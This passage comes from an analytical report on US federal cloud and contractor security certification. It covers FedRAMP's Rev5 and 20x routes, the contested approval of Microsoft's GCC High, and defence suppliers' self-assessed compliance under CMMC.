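5. **Reuse.** Other agencies issue their own authorizations from the same package without repeating the tests.
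6. **Continuous monitoring.** The vendor scans for vulnerabilities every month and reports what it hasn't fixed, and an assessor returns every year.

Monitoring is the main difference between FedRAMP and the earlier Orange Book and FIPS 140 programs. A certificate under those programs covers one fixed version of a product, while a FedRAMP authorization covers a service that its vendor keeps changing. Vendors had to get approval for each significant change, which took 4 to 12 months according to a 2023 statement by the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, quoted in FedRAMP (2025). An agency could wait most of a year for an improvement that the vendor's commercial customers already had.

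The assessors have the same incentive problem as the Common Criteria laboratories, and FedRAMP can likewise withdraw their accreditation. GSA told ProPublica that the arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet ethical and contractual standards, but that rather assumes what is in dispute.

### The 2022 act and the 2024 memorandum

FedRAMP rested on White House policy alone until December 2022, when Congress passed the FedRAMP Authorization Act. The act defines the programme as a standardized, reusable way to assess cloud services that handle unclassified information. It also requires agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate for their own purposes. An agency still has to issue its own authorization, and it can add security requirements if it shows a need for them.

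The act required the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write new guidance. OMB's memorandum M-24-15 replaced the original policy in July 2024. FedRAMP's *Timeline* summarizes the memorandum's aims as a much larger Marketplace, more automation and wider use of ordinary commercial services. Vendors would be able to deploy changes without advance approval for each one.

The memorandum also called for tougher checking. According to ProPublica, it described FedRAMP as "an expert program" that could analyse vendors' security claims, including their architectures and encryption. With more people, FedRAMP could approve many more services and examine each one more closely, and its 2024 roadmap promised a "larger, more technical" staff.

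### One vendor's route, and what it cost

A medium-sized company that wanted to sell its project-management software to the government in early 2024 first needed an agency to sponsor it. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, a trade group, wrote that July that many agencies found it hard to sponsor even one new service a year, and that several sponsored none and relied on other agencies' work.

If an agency agreed to sponsor it, the company wrote its security documents, hired an assessor, fixed the problems the assessor found and waited for the agency's decision. Once the agency approved the software, it could start using it, so the company had some income while it waited for FedRAMP's central review. By late 2024, that review was taking more than a year, and sometimes almost two. FedRAMP estimated that the whole process took two to three years for a new vendor that managed to find a sponsor.

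The cost is much less certain. GAO reported in 2024 that agencies and vendors estimated it at anywhere from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, and that nobody tracked costs consistently. In January 2026 FedRAMP proposed making companies report what their assessments cost, but it dropped the idea a month later, after public comments, according to its list of notices. Companies still have no reliable average to help them decide whether federal sales would repay the effort.

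The company would recover its costs faster if other agencies reused the review. FedRAMP counted 350 new reuse authorizations in fiscal 2025 and had roughly 500 approved services when that year ended in September. That averages less than one new agency per service, and popular services probably received most of the authorizations. Some agencies may reuse a package without telling FedRAMP, so the true figure could be higher. Outsiders can no longer follow the trend because the Marketplace stopped showing reuse figures in July 2026, according to FedRAMP's change log.

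### Agencies that didn't follow the rule

OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP, but many also bought services that hadn't been through it. GAO surveyed 24 agencies for a 2019 report, and 15 said they didn't always use the programme. One of the 15 had 90 unauthorized cloud services, and the other 14 had 157 in total. OMB wasn't effectively monitoring compliance. The rule still had an effect, since the 24 agencies' FedRAMP authorizations had risen from 390 to 926 in two years, and GAO's 2024 report found a further increase of about 60%.

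GAO also found that some agencies' security reviews were poor. ProPublica reports that FedRAMP had approved many packages despite missing details, and that its staff began to examine new ones more closely after GAO's criticism. A careless review by one sponsor can mislead every agency that reuses it.

Some agencies were still weak at monitoring in 2026. GAO urged the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration to fully implement continuous monitoring and incident response (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

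A month later the VA made clear that a cloud vendor doesn't need an existing FedRAMP certification to win a contract (Edwards, 2026, *VA Says FedRAMP Certification Not Required for Cloud Contract Bids*). This is reasonable, because under the older route a vendor can't finish the process until it has an agency customer. But an agency that has already chosen a product has a stake in a favourable review. Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud service for sensitive government data, is an extreme example of this.

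### 20x: measurements in place of narratives

In March 2025 GSA announced a new route called FedRAMP 20x. A vendor using it supplies measurements for a set of Key Security Indicators, with automated checks wherever possible, rather than writing a long description of how it meets each requirement, as it does under Rev5.

For example, to show that it protects staff accounts, a Rev5 vendor might write two pages about its policy of requiring a second proof of identity at login. A 20x vendor could instead run a program every day that examines all its accounts and reports any that lack this protection. The assessor then has to judge whether the program checks the right thing, ideally by reading its code. Agencies can see the results, and how they have changed over time, in the vendor's online "trust center".

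FedRAMP tested this at the Low level in mid-2025. It received 26 submissions and had approved 12 when it declared the pilot complete. A Moderate pilot followed from November 2025 to March 2026, with 14 submissions and eight initial approvals. FedRAMP approved more of the submissions later, so these figures aren't pass rates. By November 2026, 26 companies held pilot certifications.

FedRAMP included the permanent version in its Consolidated Rules for 2026, published that June. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the rules mandatory for everyone from 1 January 2027, including vendors approved under Rev5, and gives 11 June 2027 as the last date for new Rev5 applications. FedRAMP had already replaced its old levels with four classes and begun calling its own approval a "certification", which is more accurate because an agency official still has to authorize the service and accept the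 risk.

The dates below come from FedRAMP (2026), and the counts from FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

| Class | Replaces | Opened to 20x applicants | 20x certifications in early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready, a preliminary status | 3 August 2026 | 7 full |
| B | Low | 31 August 2026 | 12 pilot, none full |
| C | Moderate | 31 August 2026 | 14 pilot, 1 full |
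| D | High | Planned for early 2027, after a pilot | None |

The project-management company would find it much easier to start now. Coalfire's *FedRAMP 20x Class B and Class C Pipelines Are Open* (2026) confirms that applicants for those classes no longer need a sponsor. Coalfire is an assessor that sells help with certification, but the change is in FedRAMP's rules. For Class A, the company could submit a SOC 2 Type II report, an independent audit of its security controls over several months. Many business customers already ask for this report, so the company may have paid for one already. At this stage, though, the government would learn little more than a commercial buyer would. Once the company had a federal customer, it would have 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher.

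### Priority for AI services

FedRAMP gave AI services a faster route to authorization. It published criteria for prioritizing them in August 2025 and added OpenAI's ChatGPT to the priority list two weeks later. The Moderate pilot then accepted only AI services on that list, companies that had passed the Low pilot, and certain tools that other vendors or agencies needed for compliance.

ChatGPT now has a pilot certification at Class C, and Google's Gemini for Government has one at Class B. Perplexity, an AI search company, received the first full Class C certification. Agencies were already using its product under a pilot certification. Nearly 100 products had begun the 20x process by November, including some from Anthropic and Cisco.

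Perplexity's pricing suggests that vendors place a high value on entering the federal market. MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification* reports that agencies can buy the company's government product for $0.25 each through March 2027. Perplexity presumably hopes that agencies will pay more later, since that price brings in almost no revenue now.

A FedRAMP certificate concerns how well the service protects federal information. An agency can't infer from it that an AI model gives accurate answers or behaves safely.

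### More approvals with fewer people

FedRAMP approved 49 services in fiscal 2024, according to Nextgov's *GSA doubles FedRAMP authorizations compared to last year*. It approved 144 in fiscal 2025, while its budget and staff shrank. FedRAMP's public roadmap gives a budget of about $24m for fiscal 2024, about $11m for 2025 after a mid-year cut, and about $10m for 2026. The staff fell from 80 in January 2025 to 20 that July, then rose to 28 by the end of September.

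GSA credited 20x with much of the improvement and said that authorization now took about five weeks instead of more than a year. But only 13 of the year's 144 authorizations came through 20x, while the other 131 used Rev5, with its long narratives. In a July progress report, FedRAMP (2025) gave five weeks as the typical time for its own review of packages that agencies had already authorized. A Rev5 vendor still had to find a sponsor, hire an assessor and get through the agency's review before FedRAMP's review began.

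Part of the increase came from clearing a backlog. When the fiscal year started, nearly 90 services were waiting for central review, and their assessors and sponsors had already finished their work. In December 2024 FedRAMP moved almost its entire staff onto these reviews, which could account for as many as 90 of the 131 Rev5 authorizations.

FedRAMP's governing board also let the reviewers concentrate on whether agencies had the information they needed to judge the risk. FedRAMP describes the earlier, thorough reviews as an attempt to eliminate all risk.

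The pace seems to have continued. In July 2026 FedRAMP tried to contact every certified service and counted 662, roughly 160 more than at the end of fiscal 2025. The increase is an estimate from rounded totals, but the old backlog doesn't easily explain it.

### Better design or less scrutiny?

The faster Rev5 reviews of 2025 probably involved less central scrutiny. That needn't have made agencies less safe if the assessor and the sponsor had both done their work well, since a third full check would then have found little. A year's delay also does harm when it leaves an agency stuck with older software. But GAO had found weak reviews by agencies, and ProPublica reports that agencies often lack the staff to do thorough ones. MeriTalk's sources warned in 2025 that cuts at FedRAMP could push more work onto agencies that were also losing staff.

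GSA now says that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide. Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the 2024 memorandum, objects that the public doesn't expect FedRAMP to call itself a "paper-pusher" after a security failure. The memorandum refers to rigorous reviews, which fits Mill's view better, but GSA's description is closer to what an office of about two dozen people can realistically do. Former staff told ProPublica that the programme had become little more than a rubber stamp.

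The case for better design is stronger for 20x. In its review of the Moderate pilot, FedRAMP (2026) lists practices that shortened its work, such as consistent data files, a clear statement of what would count as a failed check, and assessors' comments placed beside the vendor's evidence. None of these requires the reviewer to look less closely. A daily check of every account is also better evidence than a paragraph written months earlier.

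But according to the same review, assessors weren't sure how deep their testing should go or how much it should cover. Vendors had a lot of freedom in how they demonstrated their security. FedRAMP praises this freedom as an escape from "checkbox compliance", but it also lets a vendor choose a check that its service will pass. Automation doesn't remove this problem, as OpenSSL's broken random number generator showed.

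FedRAMP made the final rules stricter than the pilot's, and by early November only eight of the products in the new process had full certifications. This suggests that FedRAMP isn't approving products automatically, although a small office working with new rules would also certify few products at first.

Most of the available figures measure speed. It would be more useful to know how many serious faults reviewers found and vendors fixed, as NIST reported for cryptographic modules, or what an independent team found when it re-examined a sample of approved services. Without such evidence, the fairest reading is that FedRAMP has reduced central scrutiny under Rev5 and built a promising but lightly tested alternative.

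### Monitoring after approval

FedRAMP learned in September 2025 that it couldn't reliably reach the vendors it had approved. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which directs the defence of civilian federal networks, had issued an emergency order about possibly compromised Cisco devices. According to FedRAMP's notices, its messages to cloud vendors about the order "systematically failed" to arrive because so many vendors had neglected their inboxes. Monthly reports and annual assessments hadn't corrected the problem.

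FedRAMP then required vendors to keep a monitored security inbox and began testing it every quarter. In the July 2026 test, the first with an immediate penalty for failure, vendors answered for 652 services but not for 10 others, even after FedRAMP emailed repeatedly and asked the agencies using those services for help. FedRAMP publicly named the 10 and gave their vendors about two weeks to submit a plan or lose certification. The requirement is small, but the test takes little effort, the result is clear, and vendors have a strong reason to comply.

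The rules on vulnerabilities are a more substantial change. In June 2026, CISA told agencies to prioritize flaws by criteria such as whether attackers were already exploiting them and whether attackers could reach them from the internet. FedRAMP concluded that the monthly scans most Rev5 vendors relied on were insufficient. It brought its replacement rules forward by about six months, to 7 December 2026, and said it would revoke the certification of any service that wasn't following them after 7 March 2027. It planned to collect progress reports through the next inbox test. The old scans had been central to continuous monitoring, so FedRAMP's conclusion implies that much of the assurance agencies had been getting was also insufficient.

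MeriTalk's *Program Shrinking to Core Feds, Monitoring Meetings Canceled* describes how FedRAMP shrank in 2025. The new approach relies more on vendors reporting automatically and less on FedRAMP staff reviewing the reports with them. This could work well for vendors that report honestly, but someone still has to notice when the data is wrong or incomplete.

### Breaches and separate government editions

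FedRAMP authorization doesn't rule out a serious breach. In 2023 Chinese state hackers got into GCC, a FedRAMP-authorized Microsoft cloud for government customers. They stole data and emails from senior officials, including the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. One case isn't enough to tell whether authorized services are safer than others. A fair comparison would need figures for similar services that never went through FedRAMP, and it would have to account for attackers having more reason to target a service that holds a cabinet member's email.

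GCC was a separate edition for government customers, and such editions limit what everyone else gains from the rule. FedRAMP wrote in 2025 that its own requirements had "effectively forced" vendors to build them, and that nearly every service it authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was aimed at government. It called these editions less effective, lower in quality and more expensive than the commercial versions. FedRAMP was arguing for its new programme at the time and gave no measurements, but its claim about what it had authorized is specific and reflects poorly on FedRAMP itself.

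Slow approval of changes helps explain why vendors ran separate government editions of their services. A vendor that put its commercial service through FedRAMP might have had to wait months before making a significant change for any customer. Running a separate edition limited that delay to government customers.

FedRAMP now lets vendors notify agencies of significant changes instead of asking permission. This removes one of the main reasons for separate government editions, but vendors still make them. Bizzdesign (2026), a Dutch software company, announced in September that FedRAMP had certified GovCloud, its dedicated service for US federal agencies. The company had sold to agencies through another certified environment since 2020. Perplexity's certificate covers its Enterprise and API Platform, which suggests a closer link to the commercial product, but the version agencies can buy for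 $0.25 is called Enterprise Pro for Government.

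## Microsoft's GCC High: approval after deployment

GCC High is Microsoft's edition of Office 365 for the most sensitive unclassified government data. It includes email, chat and document storage, and costs more than GCC, the edition that Chinese hackers broke into in 2023. FedRAMP received GCC High for review in April 2020 and approved it in December 2024, although the reviewers had written that they were not confident they could assess it.

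Most of the public evidence comes from a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica, which used internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. Some of the interviewees spoke anonymously, and Microsoft disputes parts of the account.

### The Justice Department goes first

Some Justice Department officials were nervous about putting court and law enforcement records in a cloud. The department's rules allowed only US citizens to help run its computer systems without a waiver. Its IT specialists recommended GCC High because they believed it could meet the department's security needs. An assessor hired by Microsoft examined the service, the department did its own evaluation, and in early 2020 Melinda Rogers, the deputy chief information officer, authorized it. Soon the whole department was using it.

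Her decision also put GCC High on the FedRAMP Marketplace as "in process", which showed other agencies that a major department had accepted it. FedRAMP's own review should have been fairly quick, since the assessor and the department were supposed to have applied the same requirements. But FedRAMP had begun to examine new packages more closely after GAO criticized agencies' reviews, and its staff soon noticed that important material was missing from this one.

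### The missing diagrams

FedRAMP requires services to encrypt data whenever it travels between servers. To check this, the reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which show where data travels and where the service encrypts and decrypts it. For example, an email service might decrypt a message to scan it for viruses, then send it to another server for storage. If the service doesn't re-encrypt the message before sending it, an intruder inside the network can read it. A FIPS 140 certificate can't rule this out, because it covers only the module that does the encrypting.

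Microsoft said that drawing such diagrams for every service in GCC High was too difficult, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that didn't show where data was encrypted or decrypted. FedRAMP then supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still lacked the detail the reviewers wanted. One former reviewer told ProPublica that the team "never got past Exchange". Team members said that Amazon and Google routinely provided this kind of information.

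John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact with FedRAMP, blames the problem on the lack of any standard for the diagrams. He concedes that they always lacked something, but says Microsoft had no way to know what would be enough. The company says it found other ways to share the information and provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout. Bergin's complaint is reasonable, and Orange Book vendors made much the same one in the 1980s. But it is less convincing for the period after FedRAMP supplied a template, and if the reviewers are right about Amazon and Google, other companies managed without a formal standard.

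The software may have been the larger obstacle. Two people who had helped build cloud services for federal customers said that Microsoft's own engineers had struggled for years to map its products, which were built partly on decades-old code. Tony Sager, a former NSA computer scientist who had worked with all three companies, said that Amazon and Google had built their systems from the ground up, whereas Microsoft's was not designed to keep secure and insecure parts separate. Microsoft rejects the reviewers' comparison of its systems to spaghetti but agrees that "disentangling, isolating, and hardening" them is continuous work.

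If Sager is right, Microsoft could satisfy FedRAMP only by redesigning the product, the same obstacle that the Orange Book's B2 class had faced. A redesign would presumably have cost the company far more than another round of meetings, and agencies could use GCC High in the meantime.

### What the assessors told FedRAMP

Microsoft hired Coalfire to assess GCC High, then replaced it with Kratos. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that in 2020 both firms privately admitted it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed from Microsoft for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence if they were unwilling to raise them with the client or put them in an official report.

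Kratos denies this account. It stands by its recommendation of GCC High and "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it couldn't fully examine. It says that Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary cooperation. Coalfire declined to answer questions. Microsoft says that it knows of no private warnings and that its openness with auditors made them unnecessary.

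FedRAMP thought Kratos should press Microsoft harder, so it put Kratos on a corrective action plan, which can end in loss of accreditation. Kratos disagreed with the decision but gave some of its assessors more training.

The claim about what the two firms said rests on one anonymous source, so it isn't proven. The evidence that FedRAMP had a private channel is better, because several people who had worked with the programme described it. The channel was an understandable response to the assessors' dependence on their clients, but it also let FedRAMP hear doubts that agencies reading the official report would never see.

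Meanwhile, Microsoft was using the official report to reassure customers. In the company blog post *Support for FedRAMP in Microsoft 365 Government (GCC High)*, Wakeman (2024) told them that Kratos had "successfully assessed" the service. GSA now says that assessors who find a problem should record it formally so that the vendor can fix it. That would be better for everyone who relies on the report, but assessors still have a financial reason not to record problems.

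### FedRAMP stops the review and restarts it

After the 2023 breach of GCC, the White House's chief information security officer asked FedRAMP for a briefing. Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, left it believing the White House would support him if he held Microsoft to the same standard as everyone else. In October he told Microsoft that the review was over and that the company would have to start again if it still wanted approval.

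Conrad wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on the review and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft but still didn't have the diagrams. That is about twelve weeks of full-time work for one person, spread over three and a half years, so most of the delay was not spent on scrutiny. According to minutes that ProPublica obtained, a reviewer told the Justice Department that the team had found a problem every time it managed to see inside one of the system's black boxes.

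Microsoft asked the Justice Department for help. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP "should essentially just accept" the findings of the department and the assessor. He later added that FedRAMP approved the assessment firms, so if it disliked Kratos's answers, it should have raised that with Kratos. FedRAMP did, but Bergin had a point, because a vendor can't plan for a review if passing the official assessment doesn't settle anything.

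Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, supported him and criticized FedRAMP's work, according to two people who were there. If hackers got into GCC High before FedRAMP approved it, she would be responsible for having authorized it. Removing the service would have been expensive and difficult, and the department considered GCC High an improvement on the government's old data centres. Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. Microsoft says there was "absolutely no connection" between her hiring and decisions about GCC High, and that she still believes FedRAMP improperly dismissed her department's evaluation.

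GCC High had also spread well beyond the Justice Department. Wakeman named Homeland Security, the FBI and the Treasury among the agencies using it. The Pentagon required its contractors to use cloud services that had FedRAMP authorization at the Moderate level or could show "equivalency", and Microsoft advertised that GCC High had equivalency at the High level. By Wakeman's account, the Pentagon's test for equivalency included all the work that leads to an authorization except FedRAMP's own review, which had gone badly for GCC High. His post was last updated in July 2024, nine months after Conrad had ended the review, and mentioned only "outstanding administrative concerns".

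Some contractors worried that using GCC High put them in breach of their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about the stalemate. In *Got a FedRAMP Equivalency Body of Evidence?*, Salmon (2024) told Microsoft's customers how to get the documents that assessors would want for any service without FedRAMP authorization.

FedRAMP's new permanent director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review that summer with a different team, which set the diagrams aside and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence directly. The team got through only Exchange Online and Teams, the chat and meeting service, although Wakeman's list of Office 365 services in GCC High has 18 entries. In those two services, it found fundamental problems with scanning for vulnerabilities and fixing them promptly. In its summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

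This weakens Microsoft's explanation that the trouble was a missing standard for drawings, because the second team didn't rely on drawings. Microsoft says FedRAMP never gave it this feedback. When ProPublica read the findings to Bergin, he called them "pretty damning" and said he would normally expect such language to go with a rejection.

FedRAMP authorized GCC High on 26 December 2024, subject to continued oversight. In an attached cover report, it listed the deficiencies, warned of unknown risks and advised agencies to take questions to Microsoft.

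### How use became a reason to approve

In their summary, the reviewers gave a reason for approval that had nothing to do with security: "Not issuing an authorization would impact multiple agencies that are already using GCC-H." They judged that approving the service with conditions was a "better value".

Early deployment can change the right decision, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an agency could choose another service at the start for an extra $2m, but leaving GCC High once its staff depended on it would cost $20m. Suppose too that hidden faults in GCC High carry an expected loss of $10m per agency.

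| When FedRAMP decides | Cost of refusing | Loss avoided by refusing | Cheaper decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any agency has moved | $2m for each agency that wanted it | $10m for each | Refuse |
| After one agency has moved | $20m | $10m | Approve |
| After five agencies have moved | $100m | $50m | Approve |

The service's security is the same in every row. Each agency that moves raises the cost of refusal, but also the damage a breach could do, so a large number of users isn't in itself a good argument for approval. If the expected loss were $30m per agency, FedRAMP ought to refuse no matter how many had moved.

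FedRAMP couldn't make this calculation because it didn't know the expected loss. A reviewer had told the Justice Department that the team couldn't "even quantify the unknowns". The harm from refusal was much easier to see. It would fall immediately on particular agencies, whose officials could call FedRAMP to complain, whereas the damage from a hidden fault might come years later or never.

Perhaps only a few agencies were involved. In November 2026 FedRAMP's Marketplace entry listed four authorization letters, counting both first uses and reuses. Some agencies may not have reported theirs, and the count excludes defence contractors. But one large department was evidently enough to put considerable pressure on an office as small as FedRAMP.

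Early use also reduced Microsoft's incentive to finish the review. Bergin complained that the delay was holding back sales, but Microsoft could keep its existing customers and win new ones without satisfying the reviewers. FedRAMP might have limited the problem by letting the Justice Department keep using GCC High while barring other agencies from adopting it until the review ended.

The White House tried something similar for trial use of new services. *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024), the memorandum known as M-24-15, called for temporary authorizations that would end after twelve months but could continue if the vendor was still "in-progress" towards full approval. GCC High had held that sort of status for years, so a time limit with this exception might not have stopped its use.

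### Who was supposed to judge the risk?

M-24-15 gives some support to GSA's position that FedRAMP informs agencies' decisions and doesn't itself judge whether a service is secure enough. In it, Young wrote that a FedRAMP authorization isn't an endorsement, and left each agency to decide how much risk to accept.

But Young gave FedRAMP's director the separate job of deciding how much risk is acceptable for anything called a FedRAMP authorization. She also wanted FedRAMP to "consistently assess and validate" vendors' architectures and encryption schemes, with expert teams simulating attacks where necessary. An office that only passes information to agencies isn't doing that work, so GSA's description of the role is narrower than the memorandum's.

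The approval is hard to defend even by GSA's standards. The second team found that the gaps in Microsoft's documentation would "impair the ability to make informed risk decisions". By that account, agencies did not have sufficient information, although this was at least disclosed to them in the cover report.

The law still required an agency that read the warning to presume that the assessment was adequate. Under M-24-15, the agency could reject that presumption if it found the package "wholly or substantially deficient", but it would then have to document its reasons and do any further work needed for its own authorization. Few agencies could expect to get information from Microsoft that FedRAMP had failed to get in more than four years.

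The Justice Department's experience is another reason to doubt that agencies can manage alone. In 2025 its officials learned from ProPublica that Microsoft had used engineers in China to help maintain government cloud systems, including GCC High, despite the department's rule about US citizens. Microsoft has since ended the practice. It acknowledges that the written security plan it gave the department didn't mention foreign engineers, but says it told officials about them before 2020. Even if it did, an agency that relied on the written plan wouldn't have known about them.

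Microsoft responded publicly on the day the investigation appeared. In *Built on Trust*, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) called the reporting "flawed" and said that GCC High was fully authorized after an exhaustive technical review. Lorimer described the remaining items as a normal part of FedRAMP approvals, to be dealt with under agreed plans. ProPublica accepts that conditions are common, but says they are not common after findings like these. Lorimer doesn't address the reviewers' stated lack of confidence. Microsoft separately told ProPublica that it had met the authorization's conditions.

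GSA didn't answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP had made "significant reforms to strengthen governance" since the service arrived in 2020.

Three months later, GAO's *Selected Agencies Need to Better Protect Cloud Data* (2026) gave some evidence of how well agencies handle the responsibility that GSA leaves to them. GAO examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies fully monitored only three of the eight and didn't always review vendors' reports. GAO withheld the systems' names, and the sample is too small to represent the whole government. But an agency that doesn't read its vendor's routine reports is unlikely to investigate how that vendor encrypts data between servers.

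## Self-declared compliance by defence and software suppliers

The contract clause that governs defence contractors' use of cloud services like GCC High also covers the computers in their own offices. A machine shop that makes aircraft parts, for example, may keep engineering drawings on a server. If the drawings are controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not secret, the shop has to protect them with the 110 security measures in NIST SP 800-171. The Defense Department gave its contractors until the end of 2017 to comply. Unlike C2 and FIPS 140, which set requirements for products, the clause sets requirements for a supplier's own systems, whatever it sells.

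The department had no routine test for any of this. A contractor promised to comply by accepting the clause, and the department mostly relied on that promise.

### What the auditors found

Contractors reported 248 cyber incidents between March 2015 and June 2018, and the Secretary of Defense asked for an audit. NDIA's *DoD OIG Releases Report on Audit of Contractor CUI Controls* (2019), a defence trade association's summary, says the auditors selected 26 contractors with contracts worth $1m or more, but only nine had contracts they could evaluate. According to Crowell & Moring's *Uncontrolled Information* (2019), common failings included weak passwords, logins without a second proof of identity, and poor handling of known vulnerabilities. Inside Defense reported that the military services and defence agencies had no process to check whether contractors used the required measures.

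Nine contractors are far too few to estimate how many of the department's roughly 200,000 suppliers were complying. But the failings were basic, and the auditors started work only after the deadline had passed.

In late 2020 the department began requiring contracting officers to verify compliance, and contractors began reporting their own scores. A contractor with all 110 measures in place scores 110. It loses points for each missing measure, and more for the important ones, so the lowest possible score is −203. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) pointed out that the new rule didn't apply to existing contracts unless the department extended them.

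### A score of 104

MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and Air Force, gave itself a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 a consultant told the company that its real score was −142. MORSECORP didn't correct the department's records until June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena.

MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6m, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million* (2025). The government alleged that the company had billed for its work while knowing that it hadn't met the security terms of its contracts. This would break the False Claims Act, which penalizes anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal payment. The company admitted the facts about its scores. It also admitted that it had gone years without having all the required measures in place, and had used an outside email host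 without making sure that the host met the equivalent of FedRAMP's Moderate baseline.

The two scores are 246 points apart on a 313-point scale. For more than two years, the department's records showed the company as almost fully compliant when it was largely non-compliant.

The False Claims Act lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. The whistleblower in this case received $851,000, which is a strong incentive to sue for anyone who knows that their employer's score is false. The government doesn't need to show that a breach occurred. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) describes a November 2026 settlement with ILC Dover and a related company over missing security plans, missing controls and inaccurate assessments. The government alleged no breach in that case.

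The Act can also apply to the security of products. Hogan Lovells' *Recent Developments in FCA Cybersecurity Enforcement for Government Contractors* covers seven settlements, including one for $9.8m with Illumina over gene-sequencing machines whose software allegedly contained vulnerabilities.

But the Act doesn't punish honest mistakes, and a company can easily be wrong about its own security. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their scores even as those scores reached an all-time high. Penalties do little about faults a supplier hasn't noticed, and at MORSECORP it was an outside consultant who worked out the real score.

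### Adding an outside check

The department created the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) in 2020 to check whether contractors were doing what they had already promised. The first version had five levels. After contractors complained about its cost and complexity, the department cut the number of levels to three in a revision it announced in 2021 and made final in 2024. The table is based on GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

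| Level | Information the supplier handles | Requirements | Who checks, under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | The supplier, every year |
| 2 | CUI | 110 | The supplier, every three years; an outside assessor if the CUI is defence-related |
| 3 | CUI that needs extra protection | The same 110 and 24 more | The department's own assessors, every three years |

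Suppliers at every level must also affirm each year that they still comply. Even after a company passes an outside assessment, the government therefore relies on the company's own statements for most of the certificate's three years.

Only Level 3 of CMMC added substantial new security duties. Contractors at the first two levels had been required to take the same measures for years, but now someone would check their compliance, or they would at least have to declare it formally. A contractor without the right level couldn't win the contract, which makes CMMC much more fully a purchasing rule than the clause had been.

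The department planned to introduce the programme in stages. Self-assessments began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments for Level 2 were due to start a year later, and those for Level 3 in 2027. The full programme was due to be in force in 2028.

Some contractors didn't wait to get certified. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* (2026) reports 896 final and 36 conditional Level 2 certificates in February 2026, with another 110 assessments in progress. By April the total was about 1,100, according to PJR's *CMMC April 2026 Town Hall Update* (2026). That seems to be the latest published figure, so the number certified by the end of 2026 is uncertain. It was presumably higher, but would have to be many times higher to cover a large part of the industry.

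On 13 July 2026, the department suspended outside assessments, four months before they were due to become compulsory. According to National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation* (2026), programme offices may now require only self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, and must remove any further assessment requirements from existing solicitations. The 110 measures remain compulsory, and the DoD CIO, the office that runs CMMC, says the department will still carry out "select government-led assessments". Apart from those, the department is again relying on suppliers' own declarations, almost nine years after the original deadline.

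### The cost of checking

Small firms had objected most strongly to the outside assessments, and the department gave the cost of these assessments as its main reason for the suspension. In 2021 the department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on the type. The Small Business Administration estimated in a news release (SBA, 2026) that a small firm's total compliance costs could reach about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment.

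The department counted only the cost of the assessment, while the SBA counted all costs. By the SBA's estimate, an outside check adds about $205,000, roughly a third of the total. Much of the rest presumably pays for security measures that contractors handling CUI have been required to take since 2017. An established contractor that faces those costs for the first time in 2026 probably hasn't been meeting the terms of its contract. So with its larger figure, the SBA is partly objecting to the security requirements themselves, which the department has kept.

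For a very small company, though, even the check is a serious expense. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that Lyndon Lattie, who runs a five-person firm, told a congressional hearing on 18 November 2026 that he had been quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, the assessor's fee and any repairs needed to pass. That is nearly $40,000 per employee, and a company that size may not earn the quoted amount from its defence work.

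The SBA also warned of a queue, with more than 120,000 small firms and only about 100 approved assessors. This overstates the problem, because the 120,000 includes firms that could have assessed themselves. Assessors also didn't seem overwhelmed yet in February, when 110 assessments were in progress, or about one per assessor. But demand would have risen sharply in November, and GAO found in March that the department had no documented plan for a shortage. Officials told GAO that they could grant waivers, but GAO answered that waivers wouldn't fix the shortage and that frequent use could undermine the programme.

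Lattie and other witnesses at the hearing complained that the department and its large contractors label too much information as CUI, or label it inconsistently, so a supplier has to secure a whole package of documents when only a small part is sensitive. Allison Giddens, co-owner of a Georgia manufacturer, said firms often can't remove the sensitive part of an engineering drawing without losing details that a subcontractor needs. These witnesses didn't ask for weaker security. Lattie said the department's own task force had concluded that clearer labels were the best way to reduce the number of companies facing these costs. Clearer labels seem the most useful of the proposals because they would cut costs without weakening the remaining checks.

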